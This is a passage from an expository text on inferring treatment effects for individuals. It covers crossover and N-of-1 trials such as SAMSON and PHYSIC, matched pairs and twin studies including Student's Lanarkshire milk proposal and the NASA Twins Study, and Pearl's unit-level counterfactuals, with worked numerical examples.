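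The one-pass premise makes Tuesday's patient a new unit, and Imbens and Rubin take much the same view. The statistician Andrew Gelman objects in a comment under *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, a post on his blog. He agrees that generalizing from a person today to the same person next month takes assumptions, but says that generalizing from one person to another does too. Statisticians, he writes, often estimate an average effect and then treat it as if it held for each individual. He considers this assumption just as strong, and perhaps more harmful because they seldom state it. Another commenter imagines a golf coach who can watch a hundred golfers play a hole once each, or one golfer play it a hundred times. The coach could advise that one golfer better after watching the hundred attempts.

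### How a crossover trial works

In a crossover trial, each participant gets both treatments in turn. A trial that compares a blood-pressure drug with a placebo might run as follows:

1. Patients stop their usual medication for a week or two, so that everyone starts untreated.
2. A lottery decides, for each patient, whether the drug or the placebo comes first.
3. The patient takes the first treatment for several weeks, and a nurse measures their blood pressure at the end.
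4. The patient goes through a washout period without the drug, while any effect of the first treatment wears off.
5. The patient takes the other treatment for equally long, and the nurse measures again.
6. The researchers subtract one reading from the other.

Neither the patients nor the nurses know which tablets contain the drug, because their expectations could affect the readings.

An N-of-1 trial repeats this procedure in a single patient, usually over four to six periods, according to *From concepts, theory, and evidence of heterogeneity of treatment effects*. Stephen Senn describes a common design in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles* (2024). The periods are grouped into pairs, called cycles, and the patient gets each treatment once per cycle, in random order. Three cycles give 2³ = 8 possible sequences.

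A patient's condition can still change over time when the order of treatments is randomised. Blood pressure may fall as the weather gets warmer, for example, but the drug and the placebo are equally likely to be given in the warmer weeks, so the drift adds noise to the comparison without favouring either treatment on average. The washout is meant to secure causal transience, but the design doesn't guarantee that it is long enough for the earlier treatment's effects to wear off.

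### Why one crossover is not enough

Write $d_{ij}$ for the difference between the two readings that patient i shows in crossover number j. A simple model splits it into three parts:

$$d_{ij} = \tau + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\tau$ is the average effect over all patients, and $b_i$ is this patient's lasting difference from that average. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is noise from anything that influenced the comparison this time but won't reliably do so again, such as a bad night's sleep or a few forgotten tablets. The patient's own average effect is $\tau + b_i$, but a single crossover measures only the sum of all three terms.

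In slides titled *Mastering variation* (2014), Senn imagines a crossover trial of a blood-pressure drug that the same patients then go through a second time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the first crossover 50 of 100 patients have blood pressure 16 mm Hg (millimetres of mercury) lower on the drug, and the other 50 show no difference. The drug may always work for half the patients and never for the rest, or it may lower everybody's pressure by 8 on average, with noise in each crossover adding 8 to the measured difference or subtracting 8 from it.

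| | Lasting differences | Noise only |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' own average effects | 16 for half, 0 for half | 8 for everyone |
| First crossover | 50 show 16, 50 show 0 | 50 show 16, 50 show 0 |
| Show 16 in both crossovers | 50 | 25 |
| Show 16 in one and 0 in the other | 0 | 50 |
| Show 0 in both crossovers | 50 | 25 |

After one crossover, a doctor might call half of 100 patients "responders" and take the other 50 off the drug. That is a good decision if the differences in response are lasting, but if they are noise, it deprives those 50 of a drug that works as well for them as for anyone else.

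In general, if the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the next, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(d_1, d_2) = \sigma_b^2$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the lasting departures and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. One crossover reveals only their sum, which is 64 in both columns of the table. The repeat adds the covariance, which is 64 if the differences are lasting and 0 if they are noise. If 75 of the 100 patients got the same result both times, the covariance would be 32, so half of the variation would be lasting.

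### Claims about "responders"

Senn complains that medicine is full of claims about individual response that come from testing each person once. He cites a 2013 US Food and Drug Administration report that listed the percentage of patients who don't respond to various kinds of drug. Senn traced the figures to a 2001 journal article and calls them "zombie statistics" because they keep circulating.

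*Painful dichotomies* (2016) criticizes a review of paracetamol for tension headaches by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Two hours after taking paracetamol, 59 in 100 people had no pain or only mild pain, compared with 49 in 100 on a placebo. The review concluded that only 10% of people benefited. But the same figures would arise if paracetamol shortened every headache by a quarter, reducing the average from 2.97 hours to 2.24. Everyone would then benefit, by about 45 minutes on average, although the drug would bring only one headache in ten below two hours.

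Senn also imagines 1,000 people whose untreated headaches always last at least five hours. They take a drug, and 700 of the headaches are gone within two hours. The drug could work either every time for 70% of people or 70% of the time for everyone. If all 1,000 take it again for their next headache, the same 700 recover in the first case. In the second, about 490 recover both times, 420 once and 90 not at all. The drug's effect on each of the first 1,000 headaches is certain, since none would have ended so soon without it, but one headache can't show how the person will respond next time. Senn therefore calls replication "the key to identifying individual response".

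His article *Mastering variation* (2016) concludes that many people think patients differ greatly in how a treatment affects them, but that this belief "is not based on sound statistical evidence". The article leaves open whether personal responses exist. On the slides he had written that "nobody knows".

### What a few repeats reveal about one person

Senn's 2024 tutorial analyses a simulated trial of two asthma treatments, A and B, in twelve patients. The trial measures how much air a patient can blow out in one second. Ten patients complete three cycles, one completes two, and one completes only one. Patients blow out an average of 195 mL more with B than with A.

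The trial provides no clear evidence that patients differ in any lasting way in how much B helps them, even though their average benefits range from 50 to 348 mL. Patient 6, who has the lowest average, did 147 mL worse with B in the first cycle, 88 mL better in the second and 209 mL better in the third. The noise in a single cycle has a standard deviation of 158 mL, so noise alone would give the patients' three-cycle averages a standard deviation of 158/√3, or 91 mL. The actual standard deviation of the twelve averages is only slightly larger, at 99 mL.

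To find one patient's average effect to within about 50 mL either way, a researcher would need roughly 40 cycles, which means 80 treatment periods. Few patients would agree to that, so researchers usually combine the patient's own average, $\bar d_i$, with the average for the group, $\bar d$:

$$\text{estimate for patient } i = w\,\bar d_i + (1-w)\,\bar d, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}$$

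Here k is the number of cycles the patient has completed. If half of the variation in the blood-pressure example were lasting, the patient's own result would get a weight of 1/2 after one cycle and 4/5 after four. In the asthma trial, where there is no sign of lasting differences, the best guess for patient 6 is close to the group's 195 mL, even though the patient's own result was 50 mL. So an estimate for one patient may rely heavily on other patients' results.

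### Statins and their side effects

Many people stop taking statins, which lower cholesterol, because of muscle aches or tiredness. Trials in more than 80,000 people found no more symptoms on statins than on a placebo, but this does little to help a patient who is in pain. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) therefore tested 60 such people individually in the SAMSON trial, reported in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial of Statin, Placebo, and No Treatment*.

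The participants had all given up statins because of symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year, in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. Neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tablets contained the statin. The participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day in a smartphone app, and could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became intolerable.

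| Month | Average symptom score | Tablet months stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | Not applicable |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| Statin | 16.3 | 46 of 213 (22%) |

The participants really did feel worse on statins, but they felt almost as bad on the placebo. Doctors call symptoms that come from expecting harm the nocebo effect. Its share of the extra symptoms was

$$\frac{15.4 - 8.0}{16.3 - 8.0} \approx 0.9$$

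The months without tablets also helped check causal transience. If lingering traces of the statin had caused the high scores in placebo months, they should also have raised the scores in the tablet-free months, but those scores were only about half as high.

Patients and doctors often run a cruder test by stopping the tablets and starting them again. Howard and colleagues explain that this is misleading because patients tend to stop when their symptoms are worst and restart when they feel well, so the symptoms would ease after stopping and return after restarting even if the tablets did nothing. Temporal stability fails because the patient chooses when to stop and restart. In the trial, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with the placebo, so quick relief is not evidence that the drug caused the symptoms.

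The researchers had planned to calculate the nocebo share for each participant separately. Some participants had no more symptoms in statin months than in empty months, which made the bottom of the fraction close to zero or negative. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62 to 67. The researchers then pooled everyone's scores before dividing, on the advice of an independent statistician. The 90% is therefore a figure for the group, and a few people's symptoms may still come from the drug itself.

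Individual records were still useful. One participant had almost no symptoms in any month, and another had intense symptoms all year, with or without tablets. A third had extreme symptoms in the second and third statin months but not in the first, so a single test would have missed or misjudged the pattern, depending on the month. Six months after the trial, half the participants were taking statins again, after discussing their own results with a doctor and a nurse. StatinWISE, a similar series of N-of-1 trials, also found little difference, with average scores of 1.68 on statin and 1.85 on placebo on a ten-point scale.

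### Four blood-pressure drugs

SAMSON tested whether a drug caused symptoms, while the PHYSIC trial at Uppsala University Hospital tested whether different patients need different blood pressure drugs, using the kind of repeated design that Senn recommends. *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study* (Sundström, Lind and colleagues, 2018) sets out the plan. Each patient takes four common drugs (candesartan, lisinopril, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide) one at a time in random order, and takes two of them a second time. Each of the six periods lasts seven to nine weeks and begins with a week on placebo. At the end of each period, the patient wears a monitor that records blood pressure for 24 hours. The researchers explain that without the repeats, they couldn't tell whether a patient did better on one drug because of the drug, the season or ordinary day-to-day variation.

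The results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, and PACE-CME's *Substantial variation in SBP response to common antihypertensive drugs* (2023) summarizes them for doctors. The analysis covered nearly 1,500 treatment periods in 270 patients with mildly raised blood pressure. Lisinopril worked best on average, but the best drug varied from patient to patient. Lisinopril and candesartan, which act on the same hormone system, were largely interchangeable for any given patient, but the choice between either of them and amlodipine mattered a lot.

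According to the researchers' model, giving each patient their own best drug would lower systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) by an average of 4.4 mm Hg more than a fixed choice of drug. The gain over giving everyone lisinopril would be 3.1 mm Hg, so about 1.3 of the 4.4 would come from picking the drug that works best on average, without knowing anything about the individual.

This is good evidence of lasting personal differences, at least between some of these drugs. The size of the benefit is less certain. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment*, the protocol for the later randomized trial HYPERMARKER, describes the 4.4 as a "modelled gain", since PHYSIC did not compare personalized prescribing with ordinary prescribing. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, notes that patients didn't always take their tablets and PHYSIC mostly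 concerned single drugs, although many patients need a combination.

*Acupressure and hypnosis in arterial hypertension*, a series of N-of-1 trials without drugs, had more mixed results. Blood pressure fell during one or both treatments in three patients, who had little in common in age, weight, education or expectations. Other patients did better in the control periods. A few such falls could be due to chance, and it is hard to hide from patients whether they are being hypnotized.

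### How drift and carry-over show up in the data

Carry-over is an effect that lasts into the next period. Crossover data can contain signs of it, but drift can produce much the same signs. In the invented example below, each cell gives the average blood pressure in the first period and then in the second.

| What is going on | Patients who take the drug first | Patients who take the placebo first |
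|---|---|---|
| Carry-over: the drug lowers pressure by 10, and 4 of that lasts into the next period | 140, then 146 | 150, then 140 |
| Drift: the drug lowers pressure by 8, and everyone's pressure falls by 2 in the second period | 142, then 148 | 150, then 140 |

In both rows, the drug appears to lower pressure by 6 in patients who take it first and by 10 in patients who take it second, for an average of 8. With drift, 8 is correct because the random order balances out the change over time. With carry-over, the true effect is 10, so the trial underestimates it.

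The rows differ only in that the drug-first patients' readings are 2 mm Hg higher throughout in the second row. In a very large trial, random assignment would make the two groups nearly identical at the start, so this gap would point to carry-over. In a small trial, the drug-first patients could easily have started with slightly lower pressure by chance. Detecting carry-over requires comparing different people, which the crossover design is meant to avoid and which is impossible with a single patient.

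Senn therefore advises preventing carry-over with an adequate washout and, if necessary, measuring only towards the end of each period. PHYSIC did both. Senn thinks designs meant to correct for carry-over afterwards depend on "implausible modelling assumptions", and *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* also recommends washout over statistical adjustment. An empty period like those in SAMSON also helps, because it can reveal a leftover effect.

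If a treatment's effect drifted, the results would show a trend over several cycles, but noise can produce a trend too. In the simulated asthma trial, Patient 3 does 108 mL worse with B in the first cycle, 42 mL better in the second and 246 mL better in the third. This rise of 354 mL could well be chance, because with this much noise the difference between two cycles has a standard deviation of about 223 mL.

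### Outcomes that happen only once

Some treatments change people permanently. The textbook chapter *Experiments on People and Animals* lists conditions for a crossover trial, including that no treatment should leave the subject in a very different state. Drugs that relieve the symptoms of asthma or high blood pressure meet this condition, but drugs that cure the illness don't, because a cured patient has nothing left to treat. Patients who may die before the second period are also unsuitable. Pupils who have learned Pythagoras' theorem by one method can't unlearn it and start again with another. For the same reason, Holland's fourth grader can't take the standard arithmetic course as if the new one had never happened. Van Buuren's surgery patients can't have their operations reversed, and Joe can't be tested again because he is dead.

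The same limit applies within the trials above. Doctors prescribe statins mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes. A participant in SAMSON could learn whether the tablets made her muscles ache, but repeating the monthly tests could not show whether they would prevent a heart attack ten years later. PHYSIC measured blood pressure, not strokes. In Uppsala University's announcement, *Personalised blood pressure treatment more effective* (2023), lead researcher Johan Sundström says only that patients on the right drug can "probably" get better protection against cardiovascular disease more quickly. The inference from lower blood pressure to better protection relies on studies of other people.

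### One past headache

Suppose the conditions for repeated testing are ideal. A woman has frequent headaches that never change in character, paracetamol leaves no trace by the next one, and she has completed thousands of randomized, blinded trials on herself. Her headaches end within two hours 59% of the time with paracetamol and 49% of the time with a placebo. She knows her own average effect very precisely. Yesterday she took paracetamol, and her headache was gone in an hour. Her trials cannot show whether it would have lasted more than two hours without the tablet.

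Senn's slides *Response quality and variation* (2017) describe a computer simulation he wrote of a headache trial. The program creates pairs of matching headaches, one treated with placebo and the other with paracetamol. It then deletes one headache from each pair because, as Senn writes, "I can't treat the same headache twice".

The woman's headaches are now the population, and each headache is a unit with one missing outcome. The bounds from the previous section apply to her headaches as they did to patients. Between 10% and 51% of her headaches would end within two hours only if she took paracetamol, and the drug would prolong between 0% and 41% past two hours. For a headache that ended within two hours of a tablet, the probability of necessity is between 0.10/0.59, or 17%, and 0.51/0.59, or 86%. Testing more headaches would make the 59% and 49% estimates more precise but would not narrow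 that range.

She could reasonably assume that paracetamol never makes a headache last longer, which would put the figure at 17%. Her records are compatible with that assumption but can't prove it. Even with that assumption, she couldn't tell whether yesterday's headache was one of the 17% or one of the 83%.

The model's noise term hides the same problem because it combines fluctuations that would have happened under either treatment with real changes in the treatment's effect from one occasion to the next. Repetition averages both away but can't separate them, because that would require observing both outcomes on the same occasion. Her average would give the answer for yesterday only if paracetamol had the same effect on every one of her headaches. This is Holland's assumption of constant effect, applied to one person's headaches instead of a population.

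## Do matched pairs and identical twins solve the problem?

Joyce can't have her operation again, but a patient very like her can have the other operation, and her doctors could use that patient's outcome in place of the one they will never see. A metallurgist who cuts two samples from one steel bar, heats one and compares their strength is reasoning the same way. The comparison is valid if the two units, a and b, would respond identically to either treatment:

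$$Y_a(1) = Y_b(1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y_a(0) = Y_b(0)$$

Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity. He finds an early version of the reasoning in John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 recommended comparing two cases with "every circumstance in common save one". Even when a laboratory prepares its samples very carefully, one of two that look alike may have a hidden crack.

### What the difference within a pair contains

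Suppose a gets the treatment and b doesn't. The difference between their outcomes has two parts:

$$\underbrace{Y_a(1) - Y_b(0)}_{\text{recorded difference}} = \underbrace{Y_a(1) - Y_a(0)}_{\text{effect on a}} + \underbrace{Y_a(0) - Y_b(0)}_{\text{gap}}$$

The gap is how much the two members of a pair would have differed if neither had been treated. Nobody sees $Y_a(0)$, so the records contain only the sum of this gap and the treatment's effect on $a$. Van Buuren's invented surgery patients show how misleading that sum can be when each of the three patients who had the new surgery is paired with one who had the standard kind.

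| Pair (new surgery, standard surgery) | Recorded difference in years | Effect on the patient with new surgery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| John, Torey | 14 − 8 = +6 | +1 | +5 |
| Caren, Ruth | 0 − 6 = −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Joyce, Robert | 1 − 5 = −4 | −3 | −1 |

Comparing Caren with Ruth gives exactly the right answer for Caren, because both women would have lived six years after the standard operation. It gives the wrong answer for Ruth, who would have lost three years from the new surgery, not six. John and Torey would each gain one year from the new surgery, yet the recorded difference between them is six years because John is hardier. So two people can respond equally to a treatment and still be a bad match. The hospital could not tell that Caren's pair is a good match and John's is a bad one.

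### Tossing a coin within each pair

A coin toss can decide which member of each pair gets the treatment. Write $\tau_a$ and $\tau_b$ for the two individual effects and g for the gap, $Y_a(0) - Y_b(0)$. If a gets the treatment, the recorded difference is $\tau_a + g$. If b gets it, the difference (treated minus untreated) is $\tau_b - g$. The average over the two results of the toss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_a + g) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tau_b - g) = \frac{\tau_a + \tau_b}{2}$$

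The gap between the two members of a pair cancels when we average over both possible results of the toss. For John and Torey, one result gives a difference of +6 years and the other gives −4, which average to +1. But each pair gets only one toss, so its recorded difference still includes the gap. Over many pairs, the gaps tend to cancel, and the mean of the differences approaches the average effect.

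Good matching makes this estimate more precise. Suppose, as before, that test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and tutoring adds five points on average. If researchers match pupils so closely that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 4 points, then the average effect estimated from 100 pairs has a standard error of 4/√100, or 0.4 points. Without matching, a trial would need about 1,250 pupils in each arm to be as precise.

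### One set of differences, two explanations

Suppose the researchers run the tutoring trial with a huge number of matched pairs, and the score differences within pairs have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. If the differences follow a bell curve, the tutored pupil does worse in about 11% of pairs. Tutoring may add exactly five points to every score, with the variation coming from imperfect matching. Or the matching may be perfect, and the differences vary because tutoring helps some pupils much more than others.

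| | Constant effect, imperfect matching | Perfect matching, varying effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one pupil tutored | Mean 5, standard deviation 4 | Mean 5, standard deviation 4 |
| Pupils whom tutoring harms | None | 11% |
| Pairs with neither pupil tutored | Mean 0, standard deviation 4 | No difference |
| Pairs with both pupils tutored | Mean 0, standard deviation 4 | No difference |

An ordinary matched-pair trial records only the top row, so it can't show whether tutoring harms anyone. The researchers could leave some randomly chosen pairs untutored to see how much paired pupils' scores usually differ without tutoring. If the two pupils in an untutored pair always got the same score, the difference in each of the other pairs would be the effect of tutoring on the tutored pupil. But test scores also depend on luck on the day, so no matching could be that good.

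An individual effect is the recorded difference minus the gap, so if the gaps had a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation of the effects would lie between 4 − 3 = 1 and 4 + 3 = 7 points. If the gaps in untutored pairs had a standard deviation of 4, the same as the recorded differences, a constant effect would fit the data, but so would effects that vary. For example, tutoring might help the weaker pupil in each pair more and so partly offset the gap. Researchers can rule out varying effects only by assuming that effects are unrelated to gaps.

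### Student's twins and the milk

Identical twins are the closest natural match between two people. In 1931 the statistician William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", proposed using them to fix flaws in one of the largest experiments of his day.

The previous year, schools in Lanarkshire, Scotland, had given about 10,000 children three-quarters of a pint of milk a day for four months, with another 10,000 as controls. Half the milk drinkers got raw milk and half got pasteurized. As Senn (2022) recounts in *Student and the Lanarkshire milk experiment*, each of the 67 schools had only one kind of milk, so the two could not be compared within a school. Teachers picked the children by ballot or by alphabet, but then swapped some if a group looked too well fed or too poorly nourished. The children chosen as controls were taller and heavier than the milk drinkers, by about four months' growth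 in height and three in weight. Student suspected that the teachers had unconsciously given the milk to the needier children.

The essay *The Power of Twins* quotes his alternative. He expected to find 200 to 300 pairs of twins in Lanarkshire schools, with about 50 identical pairs among every 200. A coin toss would decide which twin in each pair drank raw milk and which drank pasteurized. The staff would weigh the children every week without clothes and mark each child's fingernail, because "the mischievous ones will play tricks". He thought that 50 identical pairs would give a more reliable answer than the 20,000 children had, for 1–2% of the money.

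Student gave no calculation. The essay's calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1.56 inches for height among unrelated children of about six to eight, and 0.25 inches for the difference in height between identical twins. The largest gain that milk produced in any age group of boys was 0.083 inches. To detect a gain of that size reliably, a trial would need 143 pairs of twins or about 5,600 unrelated children in each arm. This probably exaggerates the advantage of twins, because the calculation uses variation in height, while the experiment measured growth. Comparing growth already removes most of the difference between tall and short children.

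Even on the essay's figures, we can learn little about either child from a single pair. If milk adds 0.083 inches to everyone's height, and the difference between twins' heights otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.25 inches, the twin who drank the milk would be shorter in about 37% of pairs. A mother who saw this might wrongly conclude that milk had stunted her child's growth.

### One pair of astronauts

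NASA studied only one pair of identical twins, both astronauts. One spent 340 days on the International Space Station while the other stayed on Earth. *The NASA Twins Study* (Garrett-Bakelman et al., 2019) reports on 25 months of measurements before, during and after the flight. The team collected 317 samples of blood, urine and stool and examined the brothers' gene activity, gut bacteria, arteries, eyes, thinking skills and response to a flu vaccine.

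The flight twin lost 7% of his body mass in space, while his brother gained about 4% over the study. If the flight twin would also have gained 4% on Earth, the mission reduced his body mass by 11%. If his body mass would have stayed the same, the mission reduced it by 7%. The records contain no evidence about which would have happened, because the brother's gain could reflect his own diet and habits.

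The brothers also differed before the launch. The flight twin had spent 180 days in space and his brother 54. The levels of 39 compounds in their blood differed, and only the flight twin had folds in the layer behind the retina. The ground twin also changed during the mission. One measure of chemical changes to DNA varied more in him than in his brother, and halfway through the mission he worked out the rule behind one of the thinking tests. The flight twin never did, so his results on that test looked worse in comparison.

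Garrett-Bakelman and colleagues write that with one person in space it is "impossible to attribute causality to spaceflight versus a coincidental event". They present the study as a source of hypotheses, but some of its findings are more convincing than others. The flight twin's telomeres, the protective caps at the ends of chromosomes, were 14.5% longer in space. They were longer at every measurement during the flight and shortened within about two days of his return, while his brother's hardly changed. Unrelated astronauts on missions of about six months showed similar lengthening. A coincidental event would have to match the timing of the flight and also occur in the other astronauts. The evidence for an effect of spaceflight therefore comes mostly from the timing and the other astronauts, while the twin on Earth provides a check that the laboratory's methods had not changed.

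Even if the mission was the cause, comparing the twins can't show which part of it was responsible. The flight twin was weightless, exposed to radiation and confined, and at the same time he ate only about two thirds of the calories he was expected to need. Weight loss itself may be associated with longer telomeres.

### Twins who differ in what they do

Nobody can randomly assign twins to smoke or to have a mental illness. Researchers therefore look for pairs in which one twin has the exposure and the other doesn't, and compare their health. Identical twins share their parents, their upbringing and nearly all of their genes, so none of these can explain a difference between them. But without a coin toss, the gap no longer cancels:

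$$\text{mean difference} = \text{average effect on the exposed twins} + \text{mean gap}$$

If whatever led one twin but not the other to take up the exposure also affects health, the difference between them is a biased estimate of the exposure's effect. Adding more pairs makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

Frisell, Öberg and colleagues (2012) showed in *Sibling comparison designs* that confounders siblings don't share bias a comparison within pairs more than they bias a comparison of unrelated people. If siblings resemble each other less in those confounders than in the exposure, the comparison within pairs is always more biased.

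In an invented example, everyone in one family in ten takes painkillers out of habit. In the other families, people take them only after a serious injury, which happens to 5% of people in both kinds of family. A serious injury raises the risk of depression from 10% to 30%, and painkillers don't affect that risk.

| Comparison | Depressed among painkiller users | Depressed among non-users | Apparent effect |
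|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated people | 17% | 10% | +7 points |
| Twins who differ in painkiller use | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

About a third of painkiller users have had an injury, and the rest take painkillers out of habit. Twins from families with the habit both take them, so they never enter the twin comparison. That leaves only pairs in which one twin takes painkillers because of an injury. The twin design therefore excludes the users whose habit would not have biased the comparison, and includes only those whose injuries do.

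Errors in measuring the exposure cause the opposite problem, making real effects look too small. Suppose researchers ask twins how much they drink. Two identical twins usually drink similar amounts, so much of the difference between their answers may be error. Let λ be the reliability of the measure, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences, and let ρ be the correlation between the twins' answers. If the effect is proportional to the exposure and the errors are random, the share of the true effect that shows up is

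$$\text{unrelated people: } \lambda \qquad\qquad \text{within pairs: } \frac{\lambda - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

| Reliability λ | Correlation between twins ρ | Share of effect found in unrelated people | Share found within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 0% |

In the bottom row, the twins' real exposures are identical, and every difference between their answers is error.

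Researchers often interpret a weaker association within pairs as a sign that genes or upbringing explain part of the overall association. *Familial confounding or measurement error* (Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues, 2024) tested this interpretation by simulating populations in which the exposure caused the outcome and no family factor influenced both, then drawing 500 samples from each. With 2,000 pairs, a measurement reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the usual test at the 5% level wrongly indicated family causes in about 80% of samples. Most questionnaires have a reliability below 0.9. Larger samples make this error more likely because the test detects the spurious pattern more easily.

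Researchers can sometimes check whether measurement error explains why an association is weaker between siblings than in the population. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* compares siblings in Denmark and Sweden and finds a weaker association in both countries. Danish mothers reported their own weight, but Swedish clinics measured it, so inaccurate answers are unlikely to be the main reason.

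Gustavson and colleagues list further problems. One twin's exposure may affect the other twin's health. The comparison also removes any part of the effect that works through something the twins share. Twins who differ in an exposure may not be typical of people who have it. A twin study without these problems would still estimate only the average effect on the exposed twins in such pairs. It would not show whether a particular smoker's cancer came from smoking, even if her identical twin never smoked and stayed well.

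### How alike identical twins are

An identical twin can stand in for a person only to the extent that the two would have fared alike under the same treatment. Their genomes are nearly the same. Hákon Jónsson and colleagues at deCODE genetics, an Icelandic company, sequenced 387 pairs of identical twins and their relatives. *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* (2021) reports that the twins in a pair differ by an average of 5.2 mutations that arose in the first days after conception. In about 15% of pairs, one twin carries a substantial number of these mutations that the other lacks. The company argues that researchers have attributed too much of the difference between twins to their environments, and gives autism as an example of a condition linked to such mutations.

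However, so few mutations probably can't explain most differences between twins. *Genome Sequencing and Transcriptome Profiling in Twins Discordant for Mayer-Rokitansky-Küster-Hauser Syndrome* covers five identical pairs in which only one twin had a rare womb disorder. The researchers found only one genetic difference across all five pairs, although they sequenced less thoroughly than deCODE and may have missed some. *Heritability and De Novo Mutations in Oesophageal Atresia and Tracheoesophageal Fistula Aetiology* also notes that twins who share a harmful mutation can still differ in whether they have the disease.

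Identical twins often differ in ordinary traits too. *The Power of Twins* cites a review of 17,804 traits, in which genes accounted for 48% of the variation on average and shared upbringing for 18%. The remaining 34% comes from differences between identical twins, including measurement error. If test scores with a standard deviation of 10 followed this average, the difference between identical twins' scores would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with 14 for two unrelated pupils. A twin experiment on a typical trait would therefore need about a third of the usual number of participants. The essay gives a figure of 11% because it treats the 34% as a ratio of standard deviations, when it is a ratio of variances.

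Twins resemble each other even less in whether they get a rare illness. Gustavson and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.7 between identical twins in the risk of schizophrenia. If one person in a hundred develops schizophrenia and the underlying risk follows a bell curve, only about a quarter of the identical twins of people with schizophrenia would develop it too. If one twin took a drug before falling ill and the other did not, the healthy twin would be weak evidence that the drug caused the illness, because most identical twins of people with schizophrenia stay healthy anyway.

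### Joe's twin

In Pearl's example, Joe took a treatment and died, and an ordinary trial leaves the probability that the treatment killed him anywhere between 0 and 100%. If Joe had an identical twin who was randomly assigned to go without the treatment and lived, researchers could narrow that range by measuring how alike twins are.

Suppose a large trial enrolls pairs of twins. In some pairs neither twin gets the treatment, and in 90% of those pairs both live or both die. In the other pairs a coin toss decides which twin gets the treatment, and in 90% of those pairs one lives and one dies. Half of the patients in each arm survive, as in Pearl's example, so in 45% of the pairs with one treated twin, that twin dies and the other lives, as happened to Joe and his brother.

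If Joe would have died anyway, then without treatment he would have died and his brother would have survived. Only 10% of untreated pairs have one twin die and the other survive, and a coin toss would pick the twin who dies in half of those, or 5% of all pairs. Pairs like Joe's make up 45% of split pairs, so the treated twin would have died anyway in at most 5 of those 45 percentage points. In the rest, at least 40 points, the treatment killed the treated twin, so the probability that it killed Joe is at least 40/45, or 89%.

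The calculation assumes that one twin's treatment doesn't affect the other and that Joe and his brother are like the pairs in the trial. Its result also depends heavily on how alike the twins are. If untreated twins fared alike in only 60% of pairs, and split twins differed in 60%, the minimum would fall to a third. If untreated twins were no more alike than strangers, the minimum would be zero, and his brother's outcome would be no more informative about Joe than any other patient's in the trial.

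## What do structural assumptions add, and can they be checked?

A repeated test or a twin supplies a recorded outcome to stand in for the missing one. Without either, researchers can calculate the missing outcome if they assume an equation for how the treatment and a person's background factors produce it. The equation gives an exact answer for one person. A trial can rule out many such equations, but those that remain can give opposite answers about the same person.

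### Three steps for one pupil

Pearl's procedure for a unit-level counterfactual has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the person's background factors from what happened to them.
2. **Action:** switch the treatment in the model to the one they did not get.
3. **Prediction:** calculate the outcome with the new treatment and the same background factors.

Take a tutoring trial in which tutoring raises the average score by ten points. X is 1 for a tutored pupil and 0 for an untutored one, and U stands for everything else that affects the pupil's score. Values of U are spread symmetrically around zero. One possible equation, the steady model, is

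$$\text{score} = 50 + 10X + U$$

An untutored pupil scored 63. Since 63 = 50 + U, his U is 13. With tutoring, he would have scored 50 + 10 + 13 = 73.

Another possible equation, the reversing model, is

$$\text{score} = 50 + 10X + (1 - 2X)\,U$$

Under the reversing model, an untutored pupil again scores 50 + U, so this pupil's U is still 13. A tutored pupil scores 60 − U, so he would have scored 47 with tutoring. Tutoring would have raised his score by ten points under the steady model and lowered it by sixteen under the reversing model.

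Both models fit the same trial exactly. Untutored pupils score 50 + U in both. Tutored pupils score 60 + U in the steady model and 60 − U in the reversing model, and these have the same distribution because U is symmetric around zero. Pearl's two-coin example has the same structure. Few teachers would believe that tutoring turns the best pupils into the worst, but they would be relying on what they know about pupils, because the trial contains no evidence against the reversing model.

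Wu and Wang list two things that the procedure needs: a model of how the data arise, and a way to recover the background factors from the record. The score equations meet the latter condition because each score corresponds to one value of U. A yes-or-no outcome usually doesn't, because many different patients survive. The abduction step then gives only probabilities, and Tian and Pearl average over them:

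$$P(Y_{x'} = y' \mid x, y) = \sum_u P(Y_{x'}(u) = y')\, P(u \mid x, y)$$

Here x and y are the actual treatment and outcome, and x′ and y′ are the alternatives. In the invented drug example, where the drug saves only resistant patients, this average is the probability that a patient who died without the drug was resistant, which is 2%.

Researchers seldom know a full equation. They more often assume one general property of it that is enough to pair the outcomes.

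### Constant effect

If tutoring has a constant effect, adding the same ten points to everyone's score, the pupil who scored 63 would have scored 73.

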